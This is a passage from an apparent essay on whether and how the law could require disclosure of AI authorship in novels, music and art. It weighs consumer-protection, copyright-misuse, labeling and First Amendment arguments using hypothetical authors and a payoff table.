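Noti-Victor argues that reading is a social activity. People use books and films to work out who they are, to practise understanding others and to think about politics, in a kind of dialogue with whoever made the work. He quotes the novelist Jay Caspian Kang, who thinks people read "to see the self in another self". Even a reader who follows Barthes and ignores the author's intentions can take the book as evidence of what a human can think or feel.

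Suppose a woman becomes more sympathetic to refugees after reading a novel that she believes a refugee wrote. If a model wrote it, her opinion may rest partly on testimony that nobody gave. She could still have learned something, because novelists often write well about lives they haven't led, but she would have reason to check it. A similar loss is harder to find in a puzzle game with AI-drawn tiles.

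Noti-Victor also thinks that hidden AI authorship damages human-made works. A reader who knows that any new novel might be AI-generated can no longer approach it as something a person chose to tell her, so she can judge it only as entertainment. This wider harm would justify a general rule better than the harm to any one buyer, since human authors and their readers would both lose when other people don't disclose their use of AI. Nobody has tested this prediction over years of reading, though, and Robin Hobb's regular readers, at least, have little reason to change how they read her.

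### The ghostwriter comparison

Noti-Victor defends punishing publishers for hiding their use of AI, though this may seem inconsistent when American law lets them hide ghostwriters. Noti-Victor argues that consumers strongly prefer human-made work and regard silence about AI as deceptive, and that hidden AI threatens the social role of art. A celebrity's ghostwriter deceives readers about which person chose the words, but readers are still in dialogue with a person. The ghostwriter also gets paid, so the worry about jobs doesn't apply.

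Custom also makes the deception in ghostwriting milder. Fortune (2026) traces the word "ghostwriting" to a 1908 newspaper story and notes that publishers today typically name the ghostwriter somewhere, perhaps as a "friend" in the acknowledgments. Readers who know this can look for the name, but Literary Hub's *Ghost Writing* says few do, describing readers as too fond of celebrities' first-person accounts to search for the writer behind them. If readers are content not to ask about ghostwriters, custom has made hidden ghostwriting acceptable to them, which it hasn't yet done for hidden AI authorship. In twenty years readers may expect a celebrity memoir to be written by a model, which would weaken Noti-Victor's claim that they find hidden AI authorship deceptive.

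The comparison is harder if the ghostwriter is careless and the actress using a model is careful. Suppose a ghostwriter meets an actress twice and invents most of her feelings about her mother. Another actress records forty hours of memories, has a model turn them into chapters, and corrects every page. The second book contains more of its subject's life, so it is better for a reader who wants to get to know her. Yet Noti-Victor's approach would probably require disclosure from the second actress but not the first. He could answer that the first book is also deceptive, but that the law tolerates this kind of deception. That answer is reasonable, but it means that shared humanity explains only some of what readers want from a memoir.

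### Certification, statutes and the FTC

Noti-Victor considers several ways to give consumers this information. Companies could certify their own work or adopt technology that marks AI output when a model produces it. If enough buyers prefer human work, the market should reward sellers who do this, although labels certifying work as human-made have so far been hard to verify. A statute would be more thorough. Members of Congress proposed one in 2023, but it has made little progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026).

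The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could act without a new law. It would pursue only cases in which hiding AI use misleads buyers. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that has criticized the agency's plans for AI, liability for deception ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. "Material" means likely to affect what they buy.

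Carla's silence is harder to challenge than a band biography that names four imaginary musicians, because the biography makes a false statement. In a 1984 decision about tractors, the FTC held that a seller's mere silence isn't deceptive if the circumstances give it no particular meaning. The case against Carla would depend on whether buyers take her name on the cover to mean that she wrote the book. Most people probably would, but a publisher could point to a century of ghostwritten books published under other people's names.

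The FTC would also have to show that knowing about AI authorship would change what buyers do. Pop listeners bid less for songs once they knew AI had made them, while readers bid about the same for the rest of a short story whether or not they knew AI had written it. On that evidence, a case about a hidden AI singer would be easier to win than one about a short story. JD Supra's *FTC Warns That Deceptive AI Content Ownership Claims Violate the FTC Act* describes the agency's warning to companies that promise full ownership of digital goods but deliver a limited license. The agency has not, however, made hidden AI authorship a priority.

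### Copyright misuse and Ben's novel

Noti-Victor suspects that the most politically feasible remedies are in intellectual property law. Trademark law and the right of publicity already let a singer sue over an AI imitation of her voice. For other works he turns to copyright misuse, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright whose owner has tried to extend it beyond what the law allows. In a leading case from 1990, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, a software company made customers promise not to develop competing programs for 99 years. The court wouldn't let the company enforce its copyright even against a firm that had copied its program but had never signed an agreement containing that promise.

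Noti-Victor argues that people also overreach when they claim a whole work as human-made but a model produced much of it, because the model's part belongs to the public. Suppose Ben keeps a third of the model's sentences and writes the other two-thirds himself, but registers the entire novel as his own. A website copies six chapters and he sues. The website's lawyers demand his drafts and find his conversations with the model.

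Under ordinary copyright rules, Ben would lose his claim to the model's sentences and keep his claim to his own. If the court found misuse, he couldn't enforce either claim. The table uses assumed values of $30,000 for his rights if everyone believes he wrote the whole book and $20,000 if he claims only his own part. It leaves out the existing penalties for a false application.

| | Ben discloses | Ben hides it and nobody finds out | Ben hides it and the court finds out |
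|---|---|---|---|
| Without the misuse doctrine | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| With the misuse doctrine | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

Without the doctrine, hiding never leaves Ben worse off. With it, if his chance of being found out is *p*, hiding is worth 30,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is less than the $20,000 he would get by disclosing if *p* is above one-third. If disclosure would also have cost him $10,000 in sales before the lawsuit, hiding is worth 30,000(1 − *p*) + 10,000 dollars, and disclosing is better for him only if *p* is above two-thirds.

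In practice *p* may be tiny, because misuse mostly comes up as a defense. The Regulatory Review describes private plaintiffs suing over misuse, but American courts have generally been unwilling to award money for misuse alone. An author who never sues for copying will therefore never face the question of misuse. Coral Hart could publish hundreds of novels under pen names and ignore the copiers. A film studio that regularly goes to court has much more to fear, and it has more employees who know what it did.

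The doctrine also does little to Carla, who wrote none of her novel and so has almost no copyright to lose. The penalty falls on people like Ben, who contributed a good deal themselves. Courts may let him enforce his rights again after he corrects the registration, so the threat is milder than Noti-Victor's description of a misused work as "essentially valueless" suggests. The immediate beneficiary is a website that copied six chapters. Readers who bought the novel under a false impression get nothing, though they may benefit later if other authors become more honest.

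### Privacy about methods

Opponents of a duty to disclose can reply that artists have never had to explain how they work. A novelist needn't reveal that her editor supplied the ending, and a painter needn't admit to tracing a photograph. Noti-Victor concedes that the law has never required creators to disclose exactly how they made a work.

American law does require some sellers to disclose part of how a work was made. Since the early 1970s, California has required dealers in limited-edition prints to give buyers a certificate with facts such as the printing method and whether the artist signed the print. Two prints can look the same to a buyer even if one came from the artist's own plate and the other from a photograph of a finished picture. The law requires the dealer to disclose that difference. Prints are well suited to such a rule because dealers usually know the facts and the facts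 affect the resale price. Paperbacks have little resale value, so a similar law for novels would have to be justified by what readers want to know.

California requires the dealer to disclose the method, but not the artist's reasons, assistants or abandoned attempts. A duty to disclose AI authorship could likewise be limited to whether a model wrote the text, without requiring an account of every conversation the author had with it.

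### Mixed writing

Even that narrower question may have no clear answer, because a writer can accept a model's phrase in one sentence, reject one in the next and rework a third until nobody remembers who wrote it. If most new prose is written this way, a rule that classifies books as either human or AI-generated will misdescribe most new books.

Noti-Victor would require disclosure only when AI acts as an author, by producing a central creative part of the work, and not when it only assists. He borrows this distinction from copyright, and authors already have to draw it when they register their work, so the same declaration could also inform readers. If Ben tells the Copyright Office which chapters the model drafted, he can also tell his readers in a line on the copyright page.

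But copyright protects expression, not ideas. An author who takes her whole plot from a model but writes every sentence herself has nothing to exclude from her registration, although many readers would consider the plot the most important creative element of a thriller. Dana, who used a model to improve every paragraph, might have to list changes on every page. A regulator could accept a rough answer such as "AI revised the prose throughout", which would be more informative to readers than a percentage and would save Dana from counting the changes.

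### A duty nobody can check

An unenforced duty to disclose AI authorship can reward those who hide it. In the earlier example, buyers value a human novel at $10 and an AI novel at $4. If 50 of each are on sale without labels, every novel sells for the average, $7. Now suppose the law requires labels, half the AI authors obey, and buyers know roughly how many do. The 25 labeled novels fall to $4. Two-thirds of the remaining 75 are human, so unlabeled novels rise to $8, including the 25 whose authors broke the law.

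Human authors gain a dollar a copy from this rule, as its supporters want. But the 25 authors who ignore the law also gain a dollar a copy, while the 25 who obey it lose three. Each year some of the honest ones will notice that they could earn more by not labeling their books. If all of them stop labeling, every price goes back to $7 and the rule's only effect will have been to encourage authors to lie.

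Supporters can answer that people break most laws to some extent, and that a duty to disclose at least makes concealment punishable when a former assistant talks or the drafts come out in a court case. This is persuasive for film studios, record labels and large publishers, where many people know how a work was made and one of them may complain, but much less so for a novelist working alone. A sensible statute might therefore start with companies above a certain size, though it would miss most of the AI-generated books on Amazon.

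### Authors who depend on the help

Some writers use AI because of a disability, as the dyslexic memoirist Luke Stoffel did. An exemption for assistance would cover grammar correction, and it should also cover dictation. John Milton was blind when he dictated *Paradise Lost*, and nobody thinks his scribes wrote it. Speech-to-text software does the same job as those scribes.

The exemption does not help people who need a model to supply the wording. A woman whose stroke has left her unable to form long sentences might give a model fragments and choose among its versions until one expresses what she means. Labelling the result AI-generated would be accurate, but readers may take the label to mean that she had nothing to say. She could correct them by explaining her condition, but that would mean making her medical history public.

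A label that describes the work done, such as "the author's notes, put into sentences with AI", would mislead fewer people. It might also protect her from the disclosure penalty, but the fiction experiments didn't test labels that specific. A rule could at least forbid shops to rank AI work lower in search because it is labeled. Deezer's recommendation policy in effect demotes labeled work in this way. Hiding everyone's AI use to protect her would also protect Carla, who doesn't have the same claim on readers' sympathy.

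### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts more readily allow the government to require plain facts in advertising. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Requiring a notice of AI authorship on a novel's sales page resembles that rule. Requiring the author to print the notice inside the novel is harder to defend, because the First Amendment fully protects the novel itself.

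TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes much speech regulation, notes that the FTC has generally avoided constitutional trouble by limiting itself to commercial speech. This favors Noti-Victor's more modest remedy. Misleading advertising has no constitutional protection, so a case against an invented author biography would be fairly safe, while a law requiring labels on all AI art would face an immediate challenge.

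A Vermont law on milk labels is a useful precedent. In the 1990s the state required labels for milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, although federal regulators had found no meaningful difference in the milk. A federal appeals court blocked the law in 1996, holding that "consumer curiosity alone" could not justify it. A government that required disclosure for an AI novel nobody can tell from a human one would be in much the same position. Noti-Victor's argument about art's social role therefore has some practical importance, because a state would need to show that readers have more at stake than curiosity.

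In 2014, however, another appeals court upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. It relied on consumers' interest in the information, but also on possible health concerns and the long history of such labels. AI labels on novels have no such history and do not protect health. A court would probably strike them down if it followed the milk case but might uphold them if it followed the meat case.

### Labels for everything

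The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, favors voluntary provenance labels on all content, whether a person or a model made it. The labels are machine-readable records of a file's origin and later changes. Noti-Victor also lists provenance tracking as a step industry could take, but he is mainly concerned with marking AI material.

Labeling everything has advantages. If every photograph carries a record, having one isn't an accusation, and the woman with the stroke wouldn't stand out merely because her work had a record. Nobody has to decide how much AI makes a picture "AI-generated", because viewers can read its history and apply their own standard. A voluntary system also avoids the problem of compelled speech.

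It works best for photographs, because the camera can create the record at the moment of exposure. A novelist can paste a model's chapter into a new document or type it out, and the record will show a person typing. The people with the most to hide can also decline to take part. Their files would look suspicious only if almost everyone else's carried a record, and a voluntary scheme may take many years to become that widespread.

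### Silence and lies

Much of the opposition to a disclosure duty doesn't apply to a ban on lying. A disclosure duty requires the author to volunteer that she used AI, while a ban on lying lets her keep quiet but forbids false statements, including false answers when someone asks.

| What Carla does | Disclosure duty | Ban on lying |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the novel and says nothing about AI | Breaks it | Allowed |
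| Advertises the novel as "written without AI" | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Tells a publisher who asks that she used no AI | Depends on whether she also tells readers | Breaks it |
| Refuses to answer the publisher | Depends on whether she also tells readers | Allowed |

American law already contains much of the second rule. A false advertisement can be deceptive under the FTC's test, and a false answer in a publishing contract can be a breach or a fraud. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the government can't punish a man merely for falsely claiming to have won a medal, but it left laws against fraud in place. Carla's lie to a publisher can be punished because it gets her an advance.

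A ban on lying also respects privacy better. The stroke patient can decline to discuss her methods and doesn't have to announce them to readers who never wondered. A publisher who cares about them can still reject her manuscript. The ban also wouldn't punish honest mistakes, which matters to anyone in the position Mia Ballard describes, where someone else added the AI text without telling her.

The weakness is that somebody has to ask the author. Publishers and prize juries can, and asking directly worked with several of Molly Gage's authors, but a customer buying a paperback has nobody to ask. A shop could ask every author and print the answers beside the books, including "declined to answer". Authors who dislike the question could sell elsewhere, and the government would not be compelling anyone to speak.
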